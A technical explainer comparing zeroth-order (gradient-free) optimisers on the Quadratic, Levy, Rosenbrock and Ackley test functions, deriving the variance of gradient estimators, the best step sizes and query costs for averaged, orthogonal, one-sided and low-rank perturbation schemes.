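# Comparing optimisers on synthetic test functions: Quadratic, Levy, Rosenbrock and Ackley

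## Test functions, optimisers and the two sources of slow progress

An optimiser is an algorithm that searches for the parameter values that minimise a given function, called the objective. The objective is written F(θ), where θ is a list of d parameters and d is the dimension. For a neural network, the parameters are its weights and the objective is the loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. People who design optimisers usually try them first on test functions, which are short formulas with a known lowest point. Four of these, the Quadratic, Levy, Rosenbrock and Ackley functions, have become a common first experiment for optimisers that work without gradients, and since 2025 researchers have usually run them in 10,000 dimensions.

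### What an optimiser works with

Most optimisers start somewhere and take steps. The usual guide for a step is the gradient, ∇F(θ), a list of d slopes. Each slope is the rate at which F changes when one parameter increases slightly and the others stay put. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so the simplest optimiser, plain descent, subtracts a small multiple of it:

θ ← θ − η ∇F(θ)

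Here η is the step size, or learning rate. An update rule is a formula that turns a gradient into a step. Adam, a standard update rule for neural networks, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. For each parameter, it divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that persistently steep slopes do not cause persistently large steps.

The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of F. It describes the curvature of F in every direction, which is how fast the slope changes as the optimiser moves that way. For example, the two-parameter function ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²) is a bowl stretched into a trough, and its Hessian has the curvatures 1 and 100 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two numbers are often used to summarise the Hessian. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, here 100. The effective rank is the sum of the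 Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its own axes) divided by the largest one, here 101/100 = 1.01. It is roughly the number of strongly curved directions, and this trough has one.

Newton's method is an update rule that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian before stepping. *NeST-BO* (Tang, Kudva and Paulson, 2025), whose optimiser infers both the gradient and the Hessian from function values, describes the effect as rescaling and rotating the gradient to suit the local curvature. On the trough above, one full Newton step lands on the minimum. The drawback is the Hessian's size, which reaches 100 million entries in 10,000 dimensions. The "landscape" of F is its shape over its parameters, including slopes, curvature, valleys and local minima, which are points lower than everything nearby but not necessarily lowest overall.

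Test functions are useful even when the real interest is in networks, because their minimum values are known. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on a network, so a training curve that flattens out may mean that the optimiser has reached the minimum or that it is stuck. The experimenter can tell which has happened on a test function by plotting the optimality gap, which is the current value of F minus its minimum. Researchers were using benchmarks with known global optima long before Laguna and Martí (2002) chose a set of them to compare search methods in *Experimental Testing of Advanced Scatter Search Designs for Global Optimization*.

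Another advantage of test functions, more important here, is that their exact gradients are easy to derive, which helps in studying optimisers that are not given gradients. The experimenter can withhold the true gradient and use it to check the optimiser's estimates. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this on the Quadratic by measuring the angle between estimated and true gradients. The experimenter can also give the optimiser the true gradient and test whether it gets faster.

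### The four functions

The **Quadratic** is half the squared distance from the origin:

F(θ) = ½ Σ θᵢ², summed over i = 1, …, d

Over two parameters, the quadratic is a round bowl with a minimum value of zero at θ = (0, 0). Its gradient is θ itself, so plain gradient descent moves straight towards the minimum from any point. The function is also separable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on one coordinate, so an optimiser could in principle minimise it one parameter at a time.

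The **Rosenbrock** function chains neighbouring parameters together:

F(θ) = Σ (100(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ²)² + (1 − θᵢ)²), summed over i = 1, …, d − 1

With two parameters, the sum has only one term. Its first part is zero along the parabola θ₂ = θ₁² and rises steeply on either side, while its second part falls gently to zero as θ₁ approaches 1. Together they form a curved valley with steep walls. Along the valley floor, F drops from 4 at (−1, 1) to 1 at (0, 0) and to 0 at the minimum, (1, 1). Moving off the floor from (0, 0) to (0, 1) raises F from 1 to 101. In d dimensions, the minimiser is the point whose coordinates are all one. The function is not separable, because the value of θᵢ₊₁ that makes the first part of each term zero depends on θᵢ.

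The Rosenbrock function is the oldest of the three named functions. Rosenbrock (1960), in *An Automatic Method for Finding the Greatest or Least Value*, presented a search method for functions of several variables, together with a program for Mercury, an early British computer. The method did not need a formula for the gradient, so the function has been used to test gradient-free optimisers from the start. The customary starting point is (−1.2, 1), which GAMS's *Rosenbrock Test Function* still uses. F is 24.2 there, and the optimiser has to follow the curved valley to reach the minimum. Corana, Marchesi and colleagues (1987) were already referring to the "traditional Rosenbrock valleys".

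The **Levy** function first rescales each parameter, wᵢ = 1 + (θᵢ − 1)/4, and then adds ripples to a bowl:

F(θ) = sin²(πw₁) + Σ (wᵢ − 1)² (1 + 10 sin²(πwᵢ + 1)) + (w_d − 1)² (1 + sin²(2πw_d)), with the sum over i = 1, …, d − 1

At θ = (1, …, 1) every wᵢ is 1 and every term is zero, so this point is the minimiser. The ripples create other local minima, including one in two dimensions near (3.79, 1), where F is about 1.16. An optimiser moving from there towards the global minimum in the θ₁ direction has to climb to about 2.08 before it can descend. Despite the ripples, the function is separable.

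The Levy function is named after A. V. Levy, who in 1985 published a paper with A. Montalvo on the tunnelling algorithm, a method for escaping local minima. *Terminal Repeller Unconstrained Subenergy Tunneling (TRUST) for Fast Global Optimization* describes how the algorithm alternates between ordinary descent to the nearest local minimum and a tunnelling phase, which looks for a point in another valley that is no higher than that minimum and from which descent can begin again.

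The **Ackley** function combines a wide funnel with a regular pattern of dimples:

F(θ) = −20 exp(−0.2 √(Σθᵢ²/d)) − exp(Σcos(2πθᵢ)/d) + 20 + e, with both sums over i = 1, …, d

The first exponential makes the funnel and the second makes the dimples, which repeat at roughly whole-number spacing. The minimum is zero, at the origin. An optimiser heading straight from (1, 0) to the origin starts at F = 2.64 and reaches 3.08 at the halfway point. Far from the origin the funnel is almost level, and F rises only from 19.63 at (20, 20) to 19.95 at (30, 30). The function comes to a point at its minimum, like the tip of a cone, and its gradient is undefined only there. It is not separable, because each exponential depends on all the coordinates.

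David Ackley introduced the Ackley function in a 1987 book on what he called genetic hillclimbing. According to *Ackley Function*, a page in the manual for the test-function package UQTestFuns, the original had two dimensions, and Thomas Bäck and Hans-Paul Schwefel extended it to any number in 1993. The usual search region runs from −32.768 to 32.768 in each coordinate, so the level part takes up most of it.

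The values of the four functions at a few points in the plane give a feel for how differently they are scaled:

| Function | Minimiser | F(0, 0) | F(1, 1) | F(−1, 1) | F(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rosenbrock | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 401 |
| Levy | (1, 1) | 0.72 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.28 |
| Ackley | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 6.59 |

Together, the four functions cover several of the difficulties an optimiser can face. *Optimization Test Problems*, a standard online collection from the Virtual Library of Simulation Experiments, groups its functions by shape. It classes Ackley and Levy as having many local minima, Rosenbrock as valley-shaped, and the Sphere function, which is the Quadratic without the factor ½, as bowl-shaped.

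Recent papers contain small errors and inconsistencies in these definitions. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, remark that all four functions share "the same optimal solution of zero". This is true of the minimum value, but the minimiser is at zero only for Quadratic and Ackley. In the appendix of Shu and colleagues, the Levy sum starts at i = 2, whereas the standard version, as in Berkovič (2018), in *Source code for niapy.problems.levy*, starts at i = 1. If the misprint is taken literally, the first coordinate appears only in the term sin²(πw₁), which is zero at θ₁ = −3, 1, 5 and so on, so the minimiser is no longer unique. This will hardly change a curve, because it affects only one coordinate in 10,000. A bigger problem is that Shu and colleagues name Rastrigin, a different function with many local minima, in their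 main text and the description of their plots, but give Levy in the appendix, so it is unclear which of the two they ran.

### Estimating a gradient from function values

A zeroth-order optimiser uses only function values. Each evaluation of F is a query, and the optimiser must estimate the gradient from a few queries. Evolution strategies that estimate a gradient from randomly perturbed copies of the parameters are one example.

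Sometimes the gradient is unavailable because F is computed by a simulator or on somebody else's server. The recent interest in zeroth-order methods, however, comes from their lower memory use. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, has to store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. A method that only runs the network forwards doesn't need to keep them. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace a surge of work to 2023, when Malladi and colleagues used only forward passes to fine-tune large language models (that is, to train finished models further on a narrower task). Before that, they say, zeroth-order methods in deep learning were mostly applied to inputs, such as images altered to fool a classifier, where the dimension is fairly low.

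The papers that followed often open with the test functions. Shu et al. and Qiu et al. both start with the four functions, then attack a digit classifier, and then fine-tune language models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. Shu et al. compare update rules while keeping the gradient estimator fixed, whereas Qiu et al. compare estimators under a shared update rule.

The basic estimator is simple. Pick a random vector u, called a direction. Move the parameters a short way along it, measure how much F changes, divide by the distance scale to get a slope, and multiply u by that slope. If F went up, the estimate points along u; if F went down, it points the other way. Then repeat for K directions and average:

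ĝ = (1/K) Σ ((F(θ + μuₖ) − F(θ))/μ) uₖ, summed over k = 1, …, K

The number μ is the smoothing radius, the size of the perturbation. Papers on evolution strategies write σ for it and call K the population size. This is the one-sided form, and it costs K + 1 queries per step. The two-sided form looks both ways along each direction and costs 2K:

ĝ = (1/K) Σ ((F(θ + μuₖ) − F(θ − μuₖ))/(2μ)) uₖ

A small example shows the effect of averaging. For the two-dimensional Quadratic at θ = (3, 4), the true gradient is also (3, 4). With μ = 0.1, the two-sided slope along u = (1, −1) is −1, which gives the estimate (−1, 1). This is far from the true gradient, although a small step in the opposite direction to the estimate would still lower F. Along u = (1, 1) the slope is 7, and the estimate is (7, 7). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the exact gradient. Averaging the one-sided estimates over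 the same directions gives (3.1, 4.0), which is slightly off because the one-sided slope includes some of the curvature.

Two perpendicular directions of this length cover the plane, so no part of the gradient is missing. Covering a 10,000-dimensional space takes 10,000 directions. The brute-force alternative perturbs one coordinate at a time and needs 10,001 queries per gradient. Shu and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both set K = 10. A run by Qiu and colleagues lasts 20,000 steps and uses 200,000 perturbed queries, enough for about twenty brute-force gradients.

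The direction u is commonly drawn in one of two ways. A Gaussian direction has d independent standard normal entries. A unit-sphere direction has length one and is equally likely to point anywhere. The sphere version needs an extra factor d in front of the average, because the squared component of a random unit vector along any axis averages 1/d, and the estimate would otherwise recover only 1/d of the gradient. Shu and colleagues include this factor, while Qiu and colleagues leave it out of their general formula, but omitting it only rescales the step.

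The same μ produces perturbations of different sizes in the two versions, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. A Gaussian direction in 10,000 dimensions has a length of about √10,000 = 100, so μ = 0.05 displaces the parameters by about 5 in total, or typically 0.05 per coordinate. A unit-sphere direction with the same μ displaces them by 0.05 in total.

### The smoothed objective

On average the estimator gives the gradient of a blurred version of F. The smoothed objective is the average of F over random perturbations of radius μ:

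F_μ(θ) = average over u of F(θ + μu)

When the directions u are Gaussian, F_μ(θ) is the average of F over a cloud of points centred on θ. Shifting θ shifts the cloud, so points on the leading side gain weight and points on the trailing side lose it, in proportion to u/μ. The gradient of F_μ is therefore the average of F(θ + μu) u/μ. Subtracting F(θ) from F(θ + μu) greatly reduces the noise without changing this average, because u averages to zero. The two-sided form has the same average because u and −u are equally likely.

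Shu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sphere directions. The blur then averages the function over the solid ball of radius μ, not just its surface. The difference is slight in 10,000 dimensions because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

Smoothing the Quadratic adds a constant, so the gradient doesn't change, but on a rippled function a wide enough blur averages the ripples away.

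### Two reasons for slow progress

A zeroth-order optimiser may make slow progress on a test function because the surface is hard to optimise, or because the optimiser gets too little information about it at each step.

A landscape effect is a difference in performance that remains when the optimiser receives exact gradients. An example is plain gradient descent, with exact gradients, on the round bowl ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) and the trough ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²). A step size of 1 reaches the bowl's minimum in one step, but on the trough any step size above 0.02 makes θ₂ overshoot by more each time. The best fixed step size for the trough, 2/101, shrinks each coordinate by about 2 per cent per step, so it takes 231 steps to bring them down to a hundredth of their starting size. Sampling more directions could not reduce that number, because the gradients are already exact.

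A finite-direction effect is a difference in performance that disappears as K grows without limit at a fixed smoothing radius. On the same round bowl, now in 10,000 dimensions, one step with the exact gradient still reaches the minimum. With K = 10, the estimate is a combination of ten random directions, so the step can only move θ within a ten-dimensional slice of the space. Even the best possible move within that slice removes, on average, only 10/10,000 of the optimality gap, so progress is slow even though the landscape is as easy as possible. With a large enough K, the estimate approaches the true gradient.

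Both phrases are descriptive labels rather than established technical terms, and they do not quite cover everything. Even with unlimited directions, an optimiser at a fixed μ follows the gradient of F_μ, which generally differs from the gradient of F. A difference that remains with unlimited K but disappears with exact gradients therefore comes from the smoothing. The gap between the two gradients is zero on the Quadratic. More generally, Shu and colleagues bound the average gap by μL√d, where L limits how fast each slope can change, so a small radius μ keeps it small.

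The closest baseline in the literature, recommended by Liu and colleagues, replaces the measured slope along u with the exact one, u · ∇F(θ), and leaves the rest of the estimator unchanged. They argue that if this version succeeds where the ordinary one fails, the problem is probably the zeroth-order method and not the task. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because the baseline corrects the error in each slope but still samples only K directions, so the finite-direction effect remains in full. On the Quadratic, the two-sided difference equals the exact slope for every μ, so the baseline and the ordinary optimiser would take the same slow steps, even though a single true gradient is enough to solve the problem.

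## The quadratic function: the cost of sampling few directions

The Quadratic is the control case among the four functions because it has almost none of the features that could slow an optimiser down. The function is F(θ) = ½‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Plain gradient descent with exact gradients and a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point.

Smoothing does no damage either. In the average of ½‖θ + μu‖² over Gaussian directions u, the cross term μ u · θ averages to zero and ‖u‖² averages to d. That leaves

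F_μ(θ) = ½‖θ‖² + ½μ²d

In 10,000 dimensions with μ = 0.05, smoothing raises the quadratic by 12.5 everywhere and leaves its shape unchanged. The two-sided slope is exact at every μ because the terms ½‖θ‖² and ½μ²‖u‖² appear in both F(θ + μu) and F(θ − μu) and cancel, leaving u · θ. If an optimiser with two-sided differences is slow here, the cause must be the number of directions or how the update rule uses them, not the landscape, the smoothing or the slopes. For plain descent, the effect of both can be calculated exactly.

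### How far the estimate is from the gradient

With K Gaussian directions, the two-sided estimate on the Quadratic is

ĝ = (1/K) Σ (uₖ · θ) uₖ, summed over k = 1, …, K

On average this equals θ, the true gradient. A single estimate can still be far off, and its squared length measures how far.

We start with one direction u and rotate the axes so that θ lies along the first one. Then u · θ = ‖θ‖u₁, and the squared length of (u · θ)u is ‖θ‖² u₁² (u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²). Because the entries of u are standard normal, u₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the d − 1 products u₁²uᵢ² averages 1, so the expected squared length is (d + 2)‖θ‖². *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same factor d + 2 for general smooth objectives, apart from an error that vanishes as μ goes to 0.

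Now average K of these vectors. The squared length of their sum contains K squared lengths, each (d + 2)‖θ‖² on average, and K(K − 1) dot products between different vectors. The vectors are independent and each averages θ, so each dot product averages ‖θ‖². Dividing by K² gives, with E for the average over the random directions,

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖θ‖² (1 + (d + 1)/K)

The 1 comes from the true gradient and the (d + 1)/K from sampling noise. For d = 10,000 and K = 10, the noise term is 1,000.1, so the estimate is about √1,001 ≈ 32 times as long as the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is about 1/32, or 0.03, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, at roughly 88 degrees.

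Using exact slopes would leave the noise in the gradient estimate nearly unchanged on any differentiable function. This is because each direction gives only one number about a gradient with 10,000 entries. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the variance of an estimate from one unit-sphere direction as (d − 1) times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of dimensions.

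### The best step size

One step of plain descent takes θ to θ − ηĝ. Expanding the square and using the two averages above gives the expected squared distance from the minimum:

E‖θ − ηĝ‖² = ‖θ‖² (1 − 2η + η²(1 + (d + 1)/K))

The term −2η is progress towards the minimum and the η² term is mostly sideways movement. Since F is half the squared distance, the loss changes by the same factor. Three results follow from the bracket:

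- the best step size is η = K/(K + d + 1);
- at that step size, each step multiplies the expected loss by 1 − K/(K + d + 1);
- above twice that step size, the expected loss grows at every step.

For d = 10,000 and K = 10, the best step size is 10/10,011, or about 0.001. Each step removes about 0.1% of the loss, so halving the loss takes 694 steps. Descent diverges above a step size of about 0.002. A step size of 1, which solves the problem in one step with exact gradients, would multiply the expected loss by 1,000 in a single step.

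A step size that is too large slows the optimiser more than one that is too small by the same factor. At half the best step size, the optimiser needs about a third more steps, and at a tenth, about five times as many. At twice the best step size, it makes no progress. A cautious experimenter will therefore choose a small step size, and the resulting slow progress will make the estimator look worse.

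Nearly all the benefit of extra directions comes from the longer steps they permit, so a test that raises K but leaves η alone will miss most of it. Suppose η is about 0.0001, the best value for one direction. Going from one direction to ten at that step size cuts the noise tenfold but leaves the −2η term in the same bracket unchanged, so the loss falls only 1.9 times as fast per step. With η retuned, it falls ten times as fast.

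### Steps and queries

The contraction factor determines how many steps are needed for any target reduction in expected loss. The table shows the steps and queries plain descent needs for a millionfold reduction in 10,000 dimensions, using the best step size for each K. Each step takes 2K queries with two-sided differences and K + 1 with one-sided ones. The last column assumes that μ is small enough for the slopes to be accurate.

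| Directions per step, K | Best step size | Steps | Queries, two-sided | Queries, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 138,176 | 276,352 | 276,352 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 13,824 | 276,480 | 152,064 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1,389 | 277,800 | 140,289 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 145 | 290,000 | 145,145 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 400,000 | 200,020 |
| Exact gradient | 1 | 1 | – | – |

With two-sided differences, sampling more directions per step greatly reduces the number of steps but not the number of queries. While K is much smaller than d, one step with ten directions makes almost exactly as much progress as ten steps with one direction. As K approaches d, each extra direction adds less progress, and the total number of queries rises to 400,000.

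These are averages, but single runs stay close to them. At K = 10, thousands of small random factors multiply together over a run, and the final loss typically differs from the prediction by about 5 per cent. The formula is therefore useful for judging published curves. In the 20,000 steps with K = 10 that Qiu and colleagues allow, plain descent with the best step size and accurate slopes would reduce the loss on the Quadratic by a factor of about 480 million. An optimiser that ends with a much higher loss than this was held back by its step size, its update rule or inaccurate slopes, as well as by the shortage of directions.

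Lin, Song and Xu (2026), in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied how to divide a fixed budget of queries between more steps and more queries per step, and proved bounds for several classes of smooth function. For estimators that average over directions, the bound is always best with one direction per step. Their reasoning is the same as above. Noise falls in proportion to 1/K, the number of queries per step rises in proportion to K, and the progress per direction, 1/(K + d + 1), falls as K grows. On the Quadratic, their bound for strongly convex functions (roughly, those curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) holds with equality and is the contraction factor derived here.

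They count one query per direction and leave out F(θ), the base value that every one-sided slope needs. This doesn't affect the ranking with two-sided differences, but it does with one-sided differences, because all K directions in a step share one base value. When F(θ) is counted, one-sided progress per query is K/((K + 1)(K + d + 1)), which is largest at K = √(d + 1), about 100 in 10,000 dimensions. As the last column of the table shows, 100 directions per step need about half as many queries as one. So the claim that a single direction is optimal holds for two-sided averaging, but not for one-sided averaging when every query is counted.

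Elapsed time can also matter more than the number of queries. Rando, Molinari and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* that the evaluations within one step can run in parallel. With enough processors, 20 large steps finish long before 138,176 small ones, regardless of the total number of queries.

On the round bowl, the (1+1)-evolution strategy also needs a number of steps proportional to the dimension d, although it never estimates a gradient. It tries one random perturbation at each step, keeps it if the loss falls, and adjusts the size of its perturbations according to how often they succeed. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (Morinaga, 2021) gives its known rate there as of order exp(−1/d) per step.

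### Making the directions count once

Averaging wastes some of the information in the slopes, as an example with two parameters shows. For θ = (3, 4) again, the slopes along the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 7 and 3. Averaging the two estimates gives ½((7, 7) + (3, 0)) = (5, 3.5), which is too large in the first coordinate because both directions have a positive first component and averaging counts the shared part twice. But the two slopes determine the gradient completely, because (3, 4) is the only vector (x, y) with x + y = 7 and x = 3.

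Lin and colleagues' alternative to averaging, ZO-Align, does this calculation in general. Put the K directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U and the measured slopes in a list s. The estimate is then

ĝ = U(UᵀU)⁻¹s

The matrix UᵀU holds the dot products between the directions, and its inverse corrects for their overlap. With accurate slopes, the result is the gradient's projection, the part of it that lies within the slice of space the directions span. Lin and colleagues derive this projection as the best step within the slice for a function of known maximum curvature. The best step size no longer depends on K. On the Quadratic it is 1, and each step removes a fraction K/d of the loss on average.

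Correcting for overlap between directions gains almost nothing at K = 10 in 10,000 dimensions, because random directions in so large a space are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.01 between any two. ZO-Align takes 13,809 steps to achieve the millionfold reduction, and averaging takes 13,824. Lin and colleagues also note that the ZO-Align step is nearly a rescaled averaging step when d is much larger than K. ZO-Align has a clear advantage only when K is a sizeable fraction of d. It uses 264,000 two-sided queries with 1,000 directions per step and 200,000 with 5,000. With 10,000 directions, it recovers the exact gradient and finishes in one step, using 20,000 queries.

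Sampling ten directions per step takes about 276,000 queries, nearly fourteen times as many as sampling a full set, because random directions partly repeat earlier ones. Suppose an optimiser moves along one randomly chosen coordinate axis at a time, and each exact move sets that coordinate to zero for good. After 10,000 moves, about 37 per cent of the axes have never been chosen, because others have been chosen more than once. The loss has fallen by a factor of e, about 2.7, so a millionfold reduction takes nearly fourteen such rounds. An optimiser that never repeated an axis would finish in one round. Random directions behave the same way on the round bowl, whereas ZO-Align's full set of 10,000 covers every dimension.

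The saving therefore comes from not repeating directions and, at least on this function, doesn't depend on measuring them all at the same point. An optimiser that took one direction per step, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, would also reach the minimum after 10,000 steps, because moving along one direction doesn't affect progress along the others. The theorem in favour of large K for ZO-Align applies to optimisers that draw new directions at every step without taking earlier ones into account.

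Lin and colleagues compared averaging with ZO-Align on a 1,000-dimensional quadratic with unequal curvature, unlike the round bowl. They used budgets of 20,000 and 500 queries, with ten runs per curve. As the number of directions per step grew, averaging got worse and ZO-Align got better. ZO-Align improved even with 500 queries, which are too few for a single full gradient. As a rough guide to the size of this last effect, on the round bowl one ZO-Align step with 500 directions leaves half the loss on average, while 500 steps with one direction each leave about 61 per cent.

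### Orthogonal directions

The other remedy is to prevent the overlap instead of correcting it, by drawing directions that are exactly perpendicular. Feng and Wang (2022), in *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators*, sample K perpendicular unit vectors vₖ, uniformly over all such sets, and use

ĝ = (d/K) Σ (slope along vₖ) vₖ

The variance takes two lines to find. The K vectors in the sum are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. On the Quadratic each has expected squared length (d/K)²‖θ‖²/d, and K of them make (d/K)‖θ‖². Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖θ‖², leaves

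variance = (d/K − 1)‖θ‖²

This is zero when K = d. The best step size is K/d, and a step of that size reaches the projection, the same point ZO-Align would reach from the same slice.

For independent unit-sphere directions, the corresponding variance is ((d − 1)/K)‖θ‖². Orthogonal directions reduce this by ((K − 1)/K)‖θ‖², which is always less than one squared gradient length. With K = 10 in 10,000 dimensions, they remove 0.9‖θ‖² out of 999.9‖θ‖², but with K = d they remove all of the variance. The choice between orthogonal and independent directions therefore makes little difference to a benchmark result at the usual settings, but it is decisive when K = d.

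The idea appeared earlier in work on evolution strategies. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) proves that, for two-sided differences, perpendicular directions give a strictly smaller error than independent ones without biasing the estimate. Its directions keep the random lengths of Gaussian vectors, so a small error remains even at K = d. On the Quadratic, this error has a variance of 2/d times the squared gradient length, or 0.0002 times the squared gradient length in 10,000 dimensions.

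On functions more complicated than the Quadratic, a full set of random perpendicular directions can be more accurate than the textbook method of perturbing one coordinate at a time. Feng and Wang tested both methods in 500 dimensions on a sum of sines plus an exponential term. With a perturbation of 0.1, the error was 0.038 for the textbook method and 0.00028 for random directions. Random directions spread the error from the function's higher derivatives over all coordinates, where it largely averages out. Both methods are exact on the Quadratic.

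Rando and colleagues measured how much orthogonality helps at intermediate K. They tested a least-squares problem, the Rosenbrock function and a third synthetic function in 500 dimensions, using one-sided differences, a budget of 10,000 evaluations and an automatic search for the step size. With K at a third of d, orthogonal directions performed about as well as independent ones or slightly better, and above half of d they were clearly better. This is roughly the pattern expected from the round bowl, where a step at K = d/3 leaves about 75 per cent of the loss with independent directions and 67 per cent with orthogonal ones. The corresponding figures are 67 and 50 per cent at d/2, and 50 and 0 per cent at d.

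Contrary to the prediction, Rando and colleagues found that K = d did slightly worse than K = d/2 on some functions, which they attributed to the smaller number of steps that the budget then allowed. A full set of directions could never do worse for this reason on the round bowl, because one exact gradient is enough. It can do worse where even exact gradients need many steps, as in their least-squares problem, whose curvature ranges from 1 to 10,000. The best K in an experiment therefore depends partly on the shape of the function.

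Perpendicular directions also take more computation to produce. The standard method, factorising a random matrix, takes on the order of dK² operations, or about 10¹² for a full set in 10,000 dimensions. Rando and colleagues found other methods that are about as fast as independent sampling. One of them picks K coordinate axes at random and reflects them all across the same random hyperplane, which keeps them perpendicular and requires storing only one random vector.

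### The offset in one-sided differences

So far the slopes have been exact. The one-sided slope on the Quadratic is not:

(F(θ + μu) − F(θ))/μ = u · θ + μ‖u‖²/2

The first term is the signal, and the second is an offset caused by curvature. The offset is almost the same for every Gaussian direction because ‖u‖² is always close to d. With μ = 0.05 and d = 10,000, it is about 250. If every coordinate of θ is 1, then ‖θ‖ = 100 and the signal is typically about 100, positive or negative. The offset then dominates the measured slopes, although it contains no information about where the minimum lies.

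The offset does not bias the estimate. It adds about 250 times the average of the K directions, which points at random and averages to zero. But it adds a great deal of noise. The expected squared length of ĝ grows by

μ² d(d + 2)(d + 4)/(4K)

At ‖θ‖ = 100 this makes the noise 7.25 times as large as with two-sided differences. The effect comes from sampling finitely many directions and disappears as K grows, but its size also depends on μ.

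Worse, the offset noise from one-sided differences does not shrink as θ approaches the minimum. With two-sided differences, the signal and the noise are both proportional to ‖θ‖, so the loss keeps falling by the same percentage at each step. With one-sided differences at a fixed step size, the loss levels off where the offset noise balances the progress. At K = 10 and a step size of 0.001, which is best for two-sided differences, it levels off at about 31,000. The loss would therefore rise in a run that starts from ‖θ‖ = 100, where it is 5,000. Cutting the step size to a tenth lowers the plateau to about 1,600. On a perfectly round objective with a known minimum, someone could easily mistake this plateau for a property of the function.

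Unit-sphere directions avoid nearly all of this at the same μ. Their length is 1, so the offset is μ/2 = 0.025, against a typical signal of ‖θ‖/√d = 1. The offset matters only once ‖θ‖ has shrunk to about 2.5, by which point the loss has fallen from 5,000 to about 3. An experiment that compared Gaussian with unit-sphere directions at equal μ, using one-sided differences, would find a large gap caused only by the size of the perturbation. For a fair comparison, according to *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025), the Gaussian radius should be 1/√d times the unit-sphere radius. Here the radii would be 0.0005 and 0.05, and the offset would be 2.5 per cent of the signal in both cases.

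A related condition appears in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), which introduced EGGROLL, an evolution strategy for large networks. The paper proves that the estimator behaves as if the objective were linear in high dimensions, provided that μ√d, the typical length of a Gaussian perturbation, shrinks towards zero as d grows. Raising the dimension of a test function while keeping μ fixed therefore also makes the perturbations typically longer.

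There are three ways to reduce the offset. The simplest is to use a smaller μ, which works on the Quadratic until rounding errors dominate. Two-sided differences cancel the offset exactly but need a second evaluation per direction. The third way is to subtract the average of F over the perturbed points instead of F(θ). This average is F(θ) + μ²d/2, which already contains the offset, so subtracting it leaves only μ(‖u‖² − d)/2, the effect of small variations in length between directions. This remaining term is about 3.5, compared with the original offset of 250, and the levelling-off point falls from about 31,000 to about 6.

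In practice the optimiser has to estimate the average from the values it has. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) compare each perturbed value with the mean of the other K − 1 in the same step. They call this method LOO-ROLL, for "leave one out". Qiu and colleagues use a similar baseline in their optimiser, ZoAR, but their mean also includes values from recent steps. Without that history, and with the same directions, the two estimators are algebraically identical, because ZoAR subtracts the mean of all K values, including the value itself, and divides by K − 1.

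The leave-one-out baseline loses little accuracy. When the objective is linear over the range of the perturbations, Kaya and Hashemi's variance formula, applied to ordinary Gaussian directions, gives (d + 1)/(K − 1) for K directions with the baseline and (d + 1)/K with two-sided differences, both in units of the squared gradient length. Two-sided differences use two queries per direction, so 20 queries give the accuracy of 19 directions with the baseline but only 10 with two-sided differences. When Kaya and Hashemi measured this in two blocks of a small language model, the baseline's squared error was 49 to 50 per cent lower for the same number of queries.

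The average baseline compares less favourably with ordinary one-sided differences. These use 20 queries for one base value and 19 directions, and are exactly as accurate as the average baseline if the offset is negligible. The average baseline's only advantage on the Quadratic is that it removes the offset, and the size of that advantage depends on how large a μ the experimenter chose.

### Low-rank perturbations on a small quadratic

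Kaya and Hashemi also ran an experiment on the round bowl to isolate the effect of a shortcut in EGGROLL. A network stores its weights in matrices, and a Gaussian perturbation of an m × n matrix needs mn random numbers. EGGROLL instead multiplies two thin random matrices, of sizes m × r and r × n. The product has rank r, meaning that all its columns are combinations of r columns. At r = 1 it needs only m + n random numbers, which greatly reduces the computation needed to evaluate large populations.

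Such perturbations have the same average size in every direction as Gaussian ones but cover only a small part of the space. This can change the average update on non-quadratic functions, and Kaya and Hashemi construct a case in which it pushes the optimiser away from an optimum. On quadratics, the average update equals the exact gradient at every rank and radius, so any difference between ranks must come from sampling.

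Their variance formula replaces the factor d + 1 in the noise term with

κ = mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

The results above then hold with κ in place of d + 1. Kaya and Hashemi took the function ½‖W‖² for an 8 × 8 matrix W, which has 64 parameters, and used 16 two-sided directions per step and a step size of 0.3. κ is 99 for rank-one perturbations, 69.25 for rank eight and 65 for full Gaussian perturbations, so each step multiplies the expected loss by 1.047, 0.880 and 0.856 respectively. After 25 steps, the expected loss has tripled at rank one, but has fallen to 4 per cent of its starting value at rank eight and 2 per cent with Gaussian perturbations. They also simulated 5,000 runs of 25 steps, and the average losses followed the formula.

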